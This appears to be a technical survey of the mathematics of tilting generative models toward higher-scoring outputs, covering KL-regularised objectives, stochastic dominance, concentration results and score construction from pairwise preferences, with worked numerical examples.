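# Theoretical guarantees for tilting generative models toward preferred outputs

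## Base models, preference scores and what counts as improvement

A generative model produces text, images or other outputs by drawing them at random from a probability distribution learned from examples. Developers can tilt this distribution toward better outputs by scoring each output and shifting probability from low-scoring outputs to high-scoring ones. They can do this by training the model further, drawing several outputs and keeping the best, or moving finished outputs along a learned path. Researchers have proved theorems about when tilting helps, but the theorems differ considerably in their assumptions and in how they define improvement.

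### The base model and the score

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes training a generative model as adjusting a neural network's parameters until its distribution is close to the unknown distribution behind a finite set of examples. The trained model can then generate any number of new outputs. A language model is a conditional generative model, which draws each response from a distribution that depends on the query. It builds the response piece by piece, so it can compute the probability of any complete response by multiplying the probabilities of its successive pieces. But nobody can list all possible responses, which makes any formula that sums over them hard to compute.

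The base model, written $p_0$, is the distribution before anyone applies a preference to it. The term "base" is relative, since *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses it for language models that have already been trained to follow instructions. The formulas below hold the query fixed, so $p_0(y)$ is the probability of output $y$.

A score $s(y)$ assigns a number to each output $y$. It may come from a program that checks an answer and returns 1 or 0, or from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements. The score can differ from the output's true value $v(y)$, which is what people want.

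Four outputs are enough to follow most of the theory:

| Output | Base probability $p_0$ | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 |

The average score is 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.75. The best output is the rarest, and half of all draws produce the worst one.

### Tilting

To tilt the base model, choose a non-negative increasing function $w$, multiply each output's probability by $w$ of its score, and divide by the total so that the probabilities again sum to one:

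$$p_w(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,w(s(y))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,w(s(y')).$$

The divisor $Z$ is the normalising constant. Suppose the weight doubles with each point of score, so that A, B, C and D have weights 1, 2, 4 and 8. Multiplying each output's base probability by its weight gives 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40, which sum to $Z$ = 2.10. The new probabilities are therefore 0.238, 0.286, 0.286 and 0.190. D is now nearly four times as likely as before, A is less than half as likely, and the average score has risen from 0.75 to 1.43. Two outputs with the same score would have kept their relative odds, because the weight depends only on the score.

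Doubling is a case of the exponential tilt, whose weights are $w(s) = \exp(\lambda s)$. The tilt strength $\lambda$ sets how sharply the tilt favours high scores. Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves the base model unchanged, and $\lambda = \log 2 \approx 0.69$ gives doubling. If the weights are $w(s) = s$ instead, the four probabilities become 0, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, but these depend on where the scale of scores begins. Adding one point to every score raises A's probability from 0 to 0.29. The exponential tilt avoids this problem because adding a constant to all scores multiplies every weight, and therefore $Z$, by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

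With four outputs, computing $Z$ takes one line of arithmetic. Lai and colleagues note that nobody can compute it for most high-dimensional data, so practical methods try to sample from or approximate the tilted distribution without knowing $Z$. The constant is always finite when the set of outputs is finite, as in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), but *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) has to assume that it is finite. This assumption can fail. For example, if the scores of a base model's outputs follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, then $Z$ is infinite for an exponential tilt with $\lambda \geq 1$, and the tilted distribution does not exist.

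### Measuring the shift

A strong tilt can ruin a model that was useful for many other purposes, so researchers track how far the new distribution $q$ has moved from the base. Their usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero only when the distributions coincide and is infinite if $q$ gives any probability to an output that $p_0$ never produces. For the doubling tilt it is 0.248, in natural logarithms. Exchanging the two distributions gives 0.222, so the order matters. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the divergence as a proxy for how much of the base model's general capability survives the training. It is a loose proxy, because a model can lose a rare ability altogether and still have a small divergence. A model that never produced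 D, but otherwise kept the base odds, would have a divergence of only 0.051, about a fifth of the doubling tilt's.

Win rate, the second common yardstick, is the probability that a judge who sees one output from the new model and one from the base prefers the new one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{Win}(q) = \sum_{y}\sum_{y_0} q(y)\,p_0(y_0)\,\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y_0).$$

People use the win rate because preference data consist of such comparisons. If the judge always prefers the higher score, the doubling tilt wins 68% of the time, compared with 50% for any model against itself. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make a stronger case for the measure. They require an evaluation to weight queries and outputs by how often they occur. They also require that, when each model can produce only one output, the evaluation rise with the probability that the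 judge prefers the new model's output. They prove that only win rates meet both requirements, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities. The average score meets them only under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a preference is a logistic function of the difference in scores, and real judges need not follow that model.

The standard training objective combines the average score with the KL divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, give the goal of alignment as a higher expected reward from a distribution that stays close to the reference model. The KL-regularised objective turns this into a single quantity that an algorithm can maximise:

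$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[s(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the base. The distribution that maximises $J$ is the exponential tilt with $\lambda = 1/\beta$, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) accordingly treats exponential tilting as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. At $\beta = 1/\log 2 \approx 1.44$ the base model in the example has $J$ = 0.75 and the doubling tilt has 1.07. A model that always produced D would have the highest possible average score and yet a $J$ of −1.32, because at this price the distance from a base that produces D once in twenty draws outweighs the gain. (Symbols vary between papers: Monteiro Paes and colleagues write λ for the coefficient that is β here.)

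### Three meanings of improvement

A theorem that tilting improves a model may assert any of three things. The weakest is that the average score rises.

A stronger claim is that the new distribution stochastically dominates the old one, which means that for every threshold $t$ the new model is at least as likely as the base to produce an output scoring $t$ or more:

$$\Pr_{q}(s(y)\ge t) \;\ge\; \Pr_{p_0}(s(y)\ge t) \quad\text{for all } t.$$

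*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) gives an equivalent definition by quantiles, under which the dominating variable has the larger value at every percentile. It applies this definition to a different quantity, requiring the log-ratio of trained to reference probability for preferred answers to dominate the log-ratio for rejected ones. What a dominance theorem guarantees therefore depends on which quantity it compares.

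The third claim is that nearly all probability ends up on the top set, the outputs with the highest score among those the base model can produce. In the example, the top set contains only D.

Two artificial models show how much the average can differ from the other two measures. One always produces C, and the other produces A in 70% of draws and D in 30%. The last column is again for a hypothetical judge who always prefers the higher score.

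| Model | Average score | Score ≥ 1 | Score ≥ 2 | Score 3 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Doubling tilt | 1.43 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Always C | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| A 70%, D 30% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Always producing C raises the average to 2.00 but removes the best output, so the model neither dominates the base nor puts any probability on the top set. The 70/30 model also has a higher average than the base, but it produces the worst output more often and loses more comparisons than it wins. Its higher average also depends on the spacing of the scores. If D scored 2.1 instead of 3, the ranking would stay the same, but the model's average would fall to 0.63, below the base's 0.71. Dominance does not depend on the spacing, because it uses only the order of the scores. It also implies the weaker claim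 that the average does not fall, because with scores of 0 to 3 the average is the sum of the three threshold columns, and under dominance none of them falls.

Neither artificial model is a tilt by $s$, since under a tilt the ratio of new to old probability must rise with the score. Similar distributions can come from tilting by a faulty score or from training that doesn't reach its target. The doubling tilt does dominate the base, but it leaves 81% of its probability outside the top set, so dominance doesn't guarantee concentration.

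When several outputs share the top score, concentrating on them does not determine how probability is divided among them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy case with five outputs, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Three are correct, with base probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A model that produces only the first has a perfect average score, and so does one that produces all three in their original proportions. Their KL divergences from the base model differ, at 2.30 for the first model and 0.69 for the second, the smallest value that any fully correct model can reach. The difference matters in practice. Dymetman points to growing evidence that training on automatically checked answers raises accuracy on a single attempt but reduces the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, sometimes to below the base model's level.

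### Where the idea comes from

Tilting is much older than generative models. In *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938; English translation 2018), Cramér multiplied a distribution by an exponential and renormalised it to estimate the probability of very large sums, a problem he knew from insurance. He credited a similar transformation to a 1932 paper by Fredrik Esscher. Machine learning researchers arrived at the idea through rewards. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) traces the method from Dayan and Hinton in 1997 to Peters and Schaal, who in 2007 adapted it to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. The method refits the current policy with weights proportional to reward. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) writes the update as the old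 policy times its expected return, which is a tilt with linear weights. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) contrasts this kind of optimum, which puts all probability on a single best sequence of actions, with targets built from exponentiated rewards, which leave every sequence some probability. The KL penalty came from control theory, where Kappen and Todorov independently derived the exponential solution in the 2000s. Christiano and colleagues trained systems on human comparisons in 2017, Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to language models in 2019, and Ouyang and colleagues established the now-standard recipe in 2022. Dymetman's *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) argues that the language-model literature largely rediscovered results already known in other fields.

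### What a guarantee can depend on

Any guarantee about tilting depends on some combination of the score's source, its accuracy, the base model's coverage and whether the algorithm reaches its target. The source matters because a program that checks answers produces a score directly, while with human comparisons someone has to infer the score from people's choices.

Accuracy is how closely the score $s$ agrees with the true value $v$. Suppose that D has a high score but a true value of −3, while the other three scores are right. The doubling tilt still raises the average score from 0.75 to 1.43, but the average true value drops from 0.45 to 0.29.

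Coverage is the probability that the base model gives to preferred outputs. Tilting multiplies the base model's probabilities by weights, so an output with zero probability will still have zero probability after tilting, whatever the weights are.

Finally, improvement depends on the algorithm, because a theorem about the tilted distribution doesn't cover a training run that stops short of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the best average score attainable at each KL divergence for two language tasks, safety and summarisation. Keeping the best of several samples came close to that limit, while two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it. Zhang and Ranganath also found that optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

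## Reweighting by an exact score

This section assumes that the score exactly measures what people want from an output, so that $s = v$, and that a developer can sample exactly from the tilted distribution. These assumptions separate the effect of tilting from the effects of bad scores and imperfect algorithms, and under them all three kinds of improvement can be proved in a few lines. Neither assumption is realistic, since reward models make mistakes and exact sampling from a strong tilt can require very many draws from the base model.

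Write $p_\lambda$ for the exponential tilt of strength $\lambda$ and $Z(\lambda)$ for its normalising constant:

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}.$$

In the four-output example at $\lambda = 1$, the weights of A, B, C and D are 1, 2.718, 7.389 and 20.086. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.500, 0.815, 1.108 and 1.004, which sum to $Z(1)$ = 3.428. The tilted probabilities are therefore 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293. The average score is 1.763, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.531.

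### Why the exponential tilt is optimal

The proof rewrites the KL-regularised objective $J$ as a constant minus a distance to the tilt. Taking logarithms of the definition gives

$$\log p_\lambda(y) = \log p_0(y) + \lambda s(y) - \log Z(\lambda).$$

Now take any distribution $q$ with a finite average score and a finite divergence from the base, and substitute this into its divergence from the tilt:

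$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log p_\lambda] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \log Z(\lambda).$$

Multiplying by $\beta = 1/\lambda$ and rearranging gives

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z(\lambda) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\lambda).$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The divergence in the second term is never negative, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

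$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p_\lambda}{q}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p_\lambda}{q}\right] \le \log 1 = 0.$$

Equality requires the ratio $p_\lambda/q$ to be constant, and since both distributions sum to one, they must then be the same. So the tilt is the only maximiser of $J$. Its value is $\beta \log Z(\lambda)$, and any other distribution falls short by

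$$J(p_\lambda) - J(q) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\lambda).$$

We can check this with the doubling tilt, where $\beta$ = 1.44. Its $J$ is 0.32 higher than the base model's, which equals 1.44 times 0.222, the divergence of the base from the tilt. A model that always produces D has a divergence of log 5.25 = 1.66 from the tilt, so its $J$ is 1.44 × 1.66 = 2.39 lower than the tilt's.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also derives the exponential form, by setting the derivative of a Lagrangian to zero. This gives the formula but does not by itself show how far other distributions fall short. Dymetman derives both the formula and the shortfall from the non-negativity of KL divergence alone, and extends the argument to continuous outputs by replacing sums with integrals. The shortfall applies to any distribution that training produces. In *How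 to post-train on a surrogate*, for example, $q$ is the tilt by an imperfect score, and the shortfall is the regret from using that score.

The same identity shows which distribution reaches a given average score at the smallest distance from the base. If $q$ has the same average score as $p_\lambda$, the score terms cancel and leave

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda\,\|\,p_0) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\lambda).$$

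Every other distribution with that average is therefore further from the base. For example, a developer could raise the average to 1.763 by using the base model 55% of the time and producing D the other 45%. This mixture has a divergence of 0.766, compared with 0.531 for the tilt. So the tilts give the best average attainable at each divergence, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO against this limit.

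All of this requires $Z(\lambda)$ to be finite. Dymetman states the condition as a finite exponential moment, $\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{s/\beta}] < \infty$, which holds whenever the scores have an upper bound. Without it there may be no optimum. Suppose again that the base model's scores follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, and let $\beta = 1$. A model whose scores follow an exponential distribution with a lower rate $r$ has an average score of $1/r$ and a divergence of $1/r - 1 + \log r$, so its $J$ is $1 + \log(1/r)$. This grows without limit as $r$ shrinks, so no model is optimal, because the penalty is too weak for such a heavy tail of scores.

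### The average score rises at the rate of its variance

Let $\mu(\lambda)$ be the average score under the tilt. Differentiating $\log Z(\lambda)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log Z(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_y p_0(y)\,s(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}}{Z(\lambda)} = \mu(\lambda).$$

It follows that the probability of a single output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,p_\lambda(y) = p_\lambda(y)\,\bigl(s(y) - \mu(\lambda)\bigr).$$

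An output gains probability as long as its score is above the current average. Multiplying by $s(y)$ and summing over outputs gives the rate for the average itself:

$$\frac{d\mu}{d\lambda} = \sum_y p_\lambda(y)\,s(y)\,\bigl(s(y)-\mu(\lambda)\bigr) = \mathrm{Var}_{p_\lambda}(s).$$

A variance cannot be negative, so the average never falls. It rises strictly unless every output that the base model can produce has the same score, in which case the tilt changes nothing. (If the tilt uses a score that differs from the true value, a covariance takes the place of the variance, and covariances can be negative.)

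| $\lambda$ | Average score | Variance | KL from base | Score ≥ 1 | Score ≥ 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 0.69 | 1.429 | 1.102 | 0.248 | 0.762 | 0.476 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 1.763 | 1.058 | 0.531 | 0.854 | 0.616 | 0.293 |
| 3 | 2.843 | 0.164 | 2.372 | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.858 |
| 5.3 | 2.985 | 0.015 | 2.901 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 |

In the example, the variance first grows as probability spreads from A to the other outputs, then shrinks as probability concentrates on D. Most of the gain in score comes before $\lambda = 3$. Beyond that point, the score varies too little for further tilting to increase its average much.

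The tilt's KL divergence from the base also grows with $\lambda$. It equals $\lambda\mu(\lambda) - \log Z(\lambda)$, so its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $\lambda$ times the variance of the score. The derivative of the average score is the variance itself, so the divergence grows by $\lambda$ units per point of average score. This rate is close to zero for the first improvements and reaches three units per point at $\lambda = 3$.

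Tilting can raise the average score while making some above-average outputs less likely. B scores 1, above the base average of 0.75, yet at $\lambda = 1$ its probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.238. C's probability rises until the average reaches C's score of 2, at $\lambda \approx 1.23$, and then falls as D's continues to rise. An output is more likely under $p_\lambda$ than under $p_0$ exactly when $e^{\lambda s(y)} > Z(\lambda)$, or equivalently $s(y) > \beta \log Z(\lambda)$. This threshold is the optimal value of $J$. At $\lambda = 1$ it is 1.232, so only C and D are more likely than before.

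The differentiation requires $Z$ to be finite at $\lambda$ and at somewhat larger tilt strengths. For example, suppose a base model's scores start at 1 and have a density proportional to $e^{-s}/s^2$. The tilt at $\lambda = 1$ exists and has a score density proportional to $1/s^2$, but its average score is infinite. No tilt exists for any larger $\lambda$.

### Dominance for every increasing weight

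Stochastic dominance also holds if the exponential weight is replaced by $w(s(y))$, where $w$ is any non-negative increasing function with a finite, positive average under the base model. The ratio of new to old probability is then $w(s(y))/Z$, which rises with the score. Gans derives dominance from this using Chebyshev's covariance inequality, by which two increasing functions of the same variable cannot have a negative covariance, though a direct argument also works.

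Fix a threshold $t$, and let $P$ be the base model's probability of scoring at least $t$. Let $w_+$ be the average weight of the outputs that reach the threshold and $w_-$ the average weight of the rest. Because $w$ is increasing, every weight in the first group is at least as large as every weight in the second, so $w_+ \ge w_-$. After tilting, the probability of reaching the threshold is

$$\frac{P\,w_+}{P\,w_+ + (1-P)\,w_-} \;\ge\; P.$$

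If either group is empty, the probability stays at 0 or 1. This holds for every $t$, so the tilted distribution dominates the base. At threshold 2 with $\lambda = 1$, the average weights are 10.56 and 1.64, and the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.616.

The theorem covers nonnegative linear weights and filters that discard every output scoring below a cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 4 would discard every output, so $Z$ would be zero and there would be no tilted distribution. The weights must also never decrease as the score rises. If A, B, C and D have weights 1, 4, 1 and 1, the average score still rises from 0.75 to 0.87, but the probability of scoring at least 2 falls from 0.20 to 0.105.

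Dominance also holds between two exponential tilts. Tilting with strength $\lambda_1$ and then with strength $\lambda_2 - \lambda_1$ gives the same distribution as tilting once with $\lambda_2$. The stronger tilt is therefore a tilt of the weaker one and dominates it, which is why no threshold column in the table falls as $\lambda$ increases. If a judge always prefers the higher score, an output's chance of beating a random base output increases with its score. That chance averages one half over the base model's own outputs, and dominance cannot lower the average of an increasing function, so a tilted model beats the base model at least half the time. The tilt at $\lambda = 1$ wins 76% of the time.

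Gans proves the dominance result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, treating the trained model as an exponential tilt (with λ for the KL coefficient, which is β here). Each response has a probability of being acceptable to the user, and the central assumption is that the reward equals this probability exactly. The distribution of acceptability after training then dominates the one before, both for each query and on average over queries. The result holds on average because the overall probability of exceeding any threshold is a weighted average of the probabilities for each query, none of which falls.

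Gans concludes that training raises or leaves unchanged the expected value of any objective that never falls as acceptability rises. In one of his cases, an operator can either show a response or pay a fixed cost to generate another. The operator earns one point for showing an acceptable response and incurs a loss for showing an unacceptable one. The conclusion holds whatever the costs are, so the operator need not know them when the model is trained.

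His assumption that the reward equals acceptability is stronger than dominance requires. If the reward were any increasing function of acceptability, the weight would still increase with acceptability and the same proof would hold. The reward could even use a different scale for each query, as long as it ranked the possible responses to that query correctly. The direction of the improvement depends only on this ranking, but the exact scale matters for the size of the improvement and for optimality under $J$.

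### Concentration on the best outputs

The third claim concerns very strong tilts. Let $M$ be the highest score among outputs that the base model can produce, and let $T$ be the top set, the outputs that score exactly $M$. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the tilt by $e^{\lambda M}$ gives

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{-\lambda(M - s(y))}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,e^{-\lambda(M - s(y'))}}.$$

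Outputs in the top set contribute $p_0(T)$ to the denominator at every tilt strength. Every other term shrinks towards zero as $\lambda$ grows and never exceeds the output's base probability, so the denominator as a whole approaches $p_0(T)$. Hence

$$p_\lambda(y) \to \frac{p_0(y)}{p_0(T)} \;\text{ for } y \in T, \qquad p_\lambda(y) \to 0 \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

The limit is the base model restricted to its highest-scoring outputs. Like every tilt that leads to it, the limit keeps the base model's relative probabilities among outputs with equal scores. If exactly two outputs had the top score of 3, and the base model produced one twice as often as the other, the limit would give them probabilities of two thirds and one third.

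The speed of convergence follows from the same formula. For a gap $\Delta > 0$, outputs scoring $M - \Delta$ or less contribute at most $e^{-\lambda\Delta}$ to the numerator, since their base probabilities sum to at most one. The denominator is at least $p_0(T)$, so

$$\Pr_{p_\lambda}\bigl(s(y) \le M - \Delta\bigr) \;\le\; \frac{e^{-\lambda\Delta}}{p_0(T)}.$$

In the example, $p_0(T) = 0.05$ and the runner-up C scores one point below D. The bound guarantees that at most 10% of the probability is off D when $20e^{-\lambda} \le 0.1$, or $\lambda \ge \log 200 \approx 5.3$. By exact calculation, the probability off D falls to 10% at $\lambda \approx 3.37$ and is only 1.5% at 5.3. The bound is loose because it uses a score of 2 for every inferior output, but only C scores 2, and its base probability is just 0.15.

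The required tilt strength also depends only weakly on coverage, because the base probability enters the bound only through its logarithm. If D had a base probability of 0.0005, a hundredth of its actual value, the bound would require $\lambda \approx 9.9$. The number of base samples needed to draw from the tilt can grow much faster as coverage falls. Dymetman shows that the divergence from the base approaches a ceiling of $-\log p_0(T)$ as $\lambda$ grows. In the example, this ceiling is 2.996, and the divergence has already reached 2.901 at $\lambda = 5.3$.

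When many scores lie just below the maximum, no single gap separates the top set from everything else. The average score still has a guarantee in that case. Because the divergence $\lambda\mu(\lambda) - \log Z(\lambda)$ cannot be negative and $Z(\lambda)$ is at least $p_0(T)\,e^{\lambda M}$,

$$\mu(\lambda) \;\ge\; M - \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{1}{p_0(T)}.$$

At $\lambda = 5.3$ this guarantees an average of at least 2.43, well below the actual 2.985 but without any assumption about the gap.

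Both concentration results require the base model to reach the maximum score with positive probability. Suppose instead that output $k$, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, has base probability $2^{-k}$ and score $1 - 1/k$. The scores approach 1, but no output attains it. Each tilt exists, and the average score approaches 1 as the tilt strengthens, but the probability of every fixed output tends to zero because later outputs score higher. The tilts have no limiting distribution, and their divergence from the base grows without bound.

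A maximum that exists but has zero base probability causes a similar problem, and it can arise for models whose outputs vary continuously, as those of image generators do. If the output is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the score is the number itself, only the output 1 is best. Strong tilts crowd close to 1 but never give that exact value any probability, and for large $\lambda$ their divergence from the base grows roughly as $\log\lambda - 1$. A weaker rate survives in both cases. Letting $M$ be the least upper bound of the scores, choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ smaller than $\Delta$ and replace the top set with all outputs scoring at least $M - \varepsilon$:

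$$\Pr_{p_\lambda}\bigl(s(y) \le M - \Delta\bigr) \;\le\; \frac{e^{-\lambda(\Delta - \varepsilon)}}{\Pr_{p_0}\bigl(s(y) \ge M - \varepsilon\bigr)}.$$

What tilting then guarantees is an output close to the best, at a speed that depends on how often the base model comes close.

### Scores of 0 and 1

When a program marks each answer as correct or incorrect, every quantity has an exact formula. Let $a$ be the base model's probability of a correct answer. Dymetman derives

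$$Z(\lambda) = 1 - a + a\,e^{\lambda}, \qquad \mu(\lambda) = \frac{a\,e^{\lambda}}{1 - a + a\,e^{\lambda}}.$$

Here the average score is the accuracy. Solving for the tilt strength gives

$$\lambda = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-a}{a},$$

so tilting adds $\lambda$ to the log-odds of a correct answer. To reach 90% accuracy, a base model that is right 10% of the time needs $\lambda \approx 4.4$ and one that is right half the time needs 2.2, while a model already at 90% needs no tilt. The first two correspond to $\beta$ of 0.23 and 0.45. Dymetman argues from these figures that the KL coefficient is hard to interpret, since the same value produces different accuracies from different base models. He proposes that developers choose a target accuracy instead, estimate $a$ by marking a batch of base samples, and compute $\beta$ from the formula.

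The general rate bound is nearly exact for binary scores because every wrong answer is one full point below the maximum. For the weakest of these models, the bound gives $\lambda = \log 100 \approx 4.6$, compared with the true value of 4.4.

As the tilt strengthens, the tilted model $p_\lambda$ approaches $p_T$, the base model restricted to correct answers. Dymetman measures how close the two are in three ways. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, equals the tilted model's remaining probability of a wrong answer. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_\lambda)$ equals $-\log\mu(\lambda)$, which is 0.105 at 90% accuracy and also goes to zero. But the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda\,\|\,p_T)$, is infinite at every tilt strength, because $p_\lambda$ always gives wrong answers some probability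 and $p_T$ gives them none. A developer therefore cannot skip the tilts and train a model $q$ directly on $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_T)$, which is infinite for any standard language model because such models give every sequence some probability.

Using a strong tilt as the target avoids the infinity, but a model with nearly the maximum $J$ may still not resemble $p_T$. Dymetman compares two models in the five-output case, where the wrong answers each have base probability 0.25. One model is 93% accurate and keeps the base proportions among correct answers, so its total variation distance from $p_T$ is 0.07. The other is 98% accurate but produces a single answer 88% of the time, and its distance is 0.54. Their divergences from the base are 0.441 and 1.223, so once $\lambda$ exceeds about 16, the second model's extra five points of accuracy outweigh its loss of variety and give it the higher $J$.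 This ranking does no harm if training reaches the tilt itself, but it matters when the available family of models cannot represent the tilt.

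## Getting a score from pairwise comparisons

Most preference data record which of two outputs a rater picked, not a score for each. To tilt a model, a developer must first turn many such choices into a score for each output. The notation $P(y \succ y')$ means the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, with $P(y \succ y) = 1/2$. Researchers construct scores from these probabilities in three main ways.

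### Three constructions

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supposes that each output has a score $r(y)$ and that

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\bigl(r(y) - r(y')\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

An output wins 73% of comparisons when its score is one point higher than the other output's, and 95% when it is three points higher. A developer fits the scores by maximum likelihood, maximising $\sum_i \log \sigma(r(y_i^+) - r(y_i^-))$ over the recorded pairs of winner $y_i^+$ and loser $y_i^-$. The data determine only the differences between scores, which is enough for an exponential tilt.

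The other two constructions average over opponents drawn from the base model. One averages the log-odds of winning and the other the probability of winning:

$$\ell(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_0}\!\left[\log\frac{P(y\succ y')}{1-P(y\succ y')}\right], \qquad b(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_0}\bigl[P(y\succ y')\bigr].$$

The second, $b$, is a Borda score, named after a voting rule. Its average over a model's outputs is that model's win rate against the base, so tilting by $b$ maximises the win rate minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

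If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are $r(y) - r(y')$, and $\ell(y)$ equals $r(y)$ minus a constant. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use this identity to show that tilting by either score gives the same model. The Borda score is then an increasing function of $r$, so all three constructions rank outputs alike. For the four outputs of the earlier example, with their scores read as Bradley–Terry scores:

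| Output | $r$ | $\ell$ | $b$ | Tilt by $r$ or $\ell$, $\lambda=1$ | Tilt by $b$, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.75 | 0.351 | 0.146 | 0.424 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.238 | 0.314 |
| C | 2 | 1.25 | 0.748 | 0.323 | 0.189 |
| D | 3 | 2.25 | 0.875 | 0.293 | 0.072 |

The same tilt strength has a much weaker effect on the Borda scale, where D leads C by 0.127 instead of a full point. By the rate bound in the previous section, concentrating on D takes about eight times the tilt strength. The gaps also shrink by different factors, so no single change of $\lambda$ makes the two tilts match.

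When the Bradley–Terry model is false, a developer can still fit it. Suppose that the data are unlimited and that both outputs in each pair come independently from the base model. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero then gives, for every output,

$$\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,\sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(y')\bigr) = b(y).$$

The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for all outputs, so the fitted scores rank outputs as the Borda score does. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for uniformly drawn pairs, unlimited data and a score that can take any value on any output, with a small penalty on large scores to ensure that a solution exists. The weights of a tilt by the fitted score therefore increase with $b$, so by the dominance theorem its win rate against the base is at least one half, even if the model behind the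 fit is wrong.

Average log-odds have no such protection. Azar and colleagues give an example with four equally likely outputs. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time each, while the fourth beats every other output 75% of the time. They report that at $\beta = 0.1$ a method based on the Bradley–Terry likelihood chose the first output and a tilt by $b$ chose the fourth. Exact calculation from their probabilities doesn't reproduce this disagreement, because the fourth output leads on both average log-odds (0.82 to 0.60) and average win probability (0.69 to 0.50). But if the 99% becomes 99.9%, the first output leads on average log-odds (1.18 to 0.82), even though its average win probability is still just under 0.50. A strong tilt by $\ell$ would then produce a model that loses to the base slightly more often than it wins.

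### When one output always wins

Take two equally likely outputs, and let the first beat the second with probability $P$. The two differ by $\log(P/(1-P))$ in average log-odds and by $P - \tfrac12$ in average win probability. With a heavy KL penalty, $\beta = 10$, the tilts give the winner these probabilities:

| $P$ | Tilt by $\ell$ | Tilt by $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.535 | 0.507 |
| 0.99 | 0.613 | 0.512 |
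| 0.9999 | 0.715 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.512 |

At $P = 1$ the log-odds are infinite, so the loser's probability is zero whatever the value of $\beta$, and the penalty no longer restrains the tilt. By contrast, the Borda difference never exceeds one half. The winner's probability is then $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which a developer can still set anywhere between one half and one by choosing $\beta$. Azar and colleagues made this observation.

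As the table shows, the log-odds do little harm at this penalty unless preferences are extremely one-sided. Small samples are a more common problem. If the true $P$ is 0.8 and the data contain three comparisons of the pair, the better output wins all three 51% of the time. The estimated log-odds are then infinite, and the fitted tilt gives the better output probability 1 instead of 0.535.

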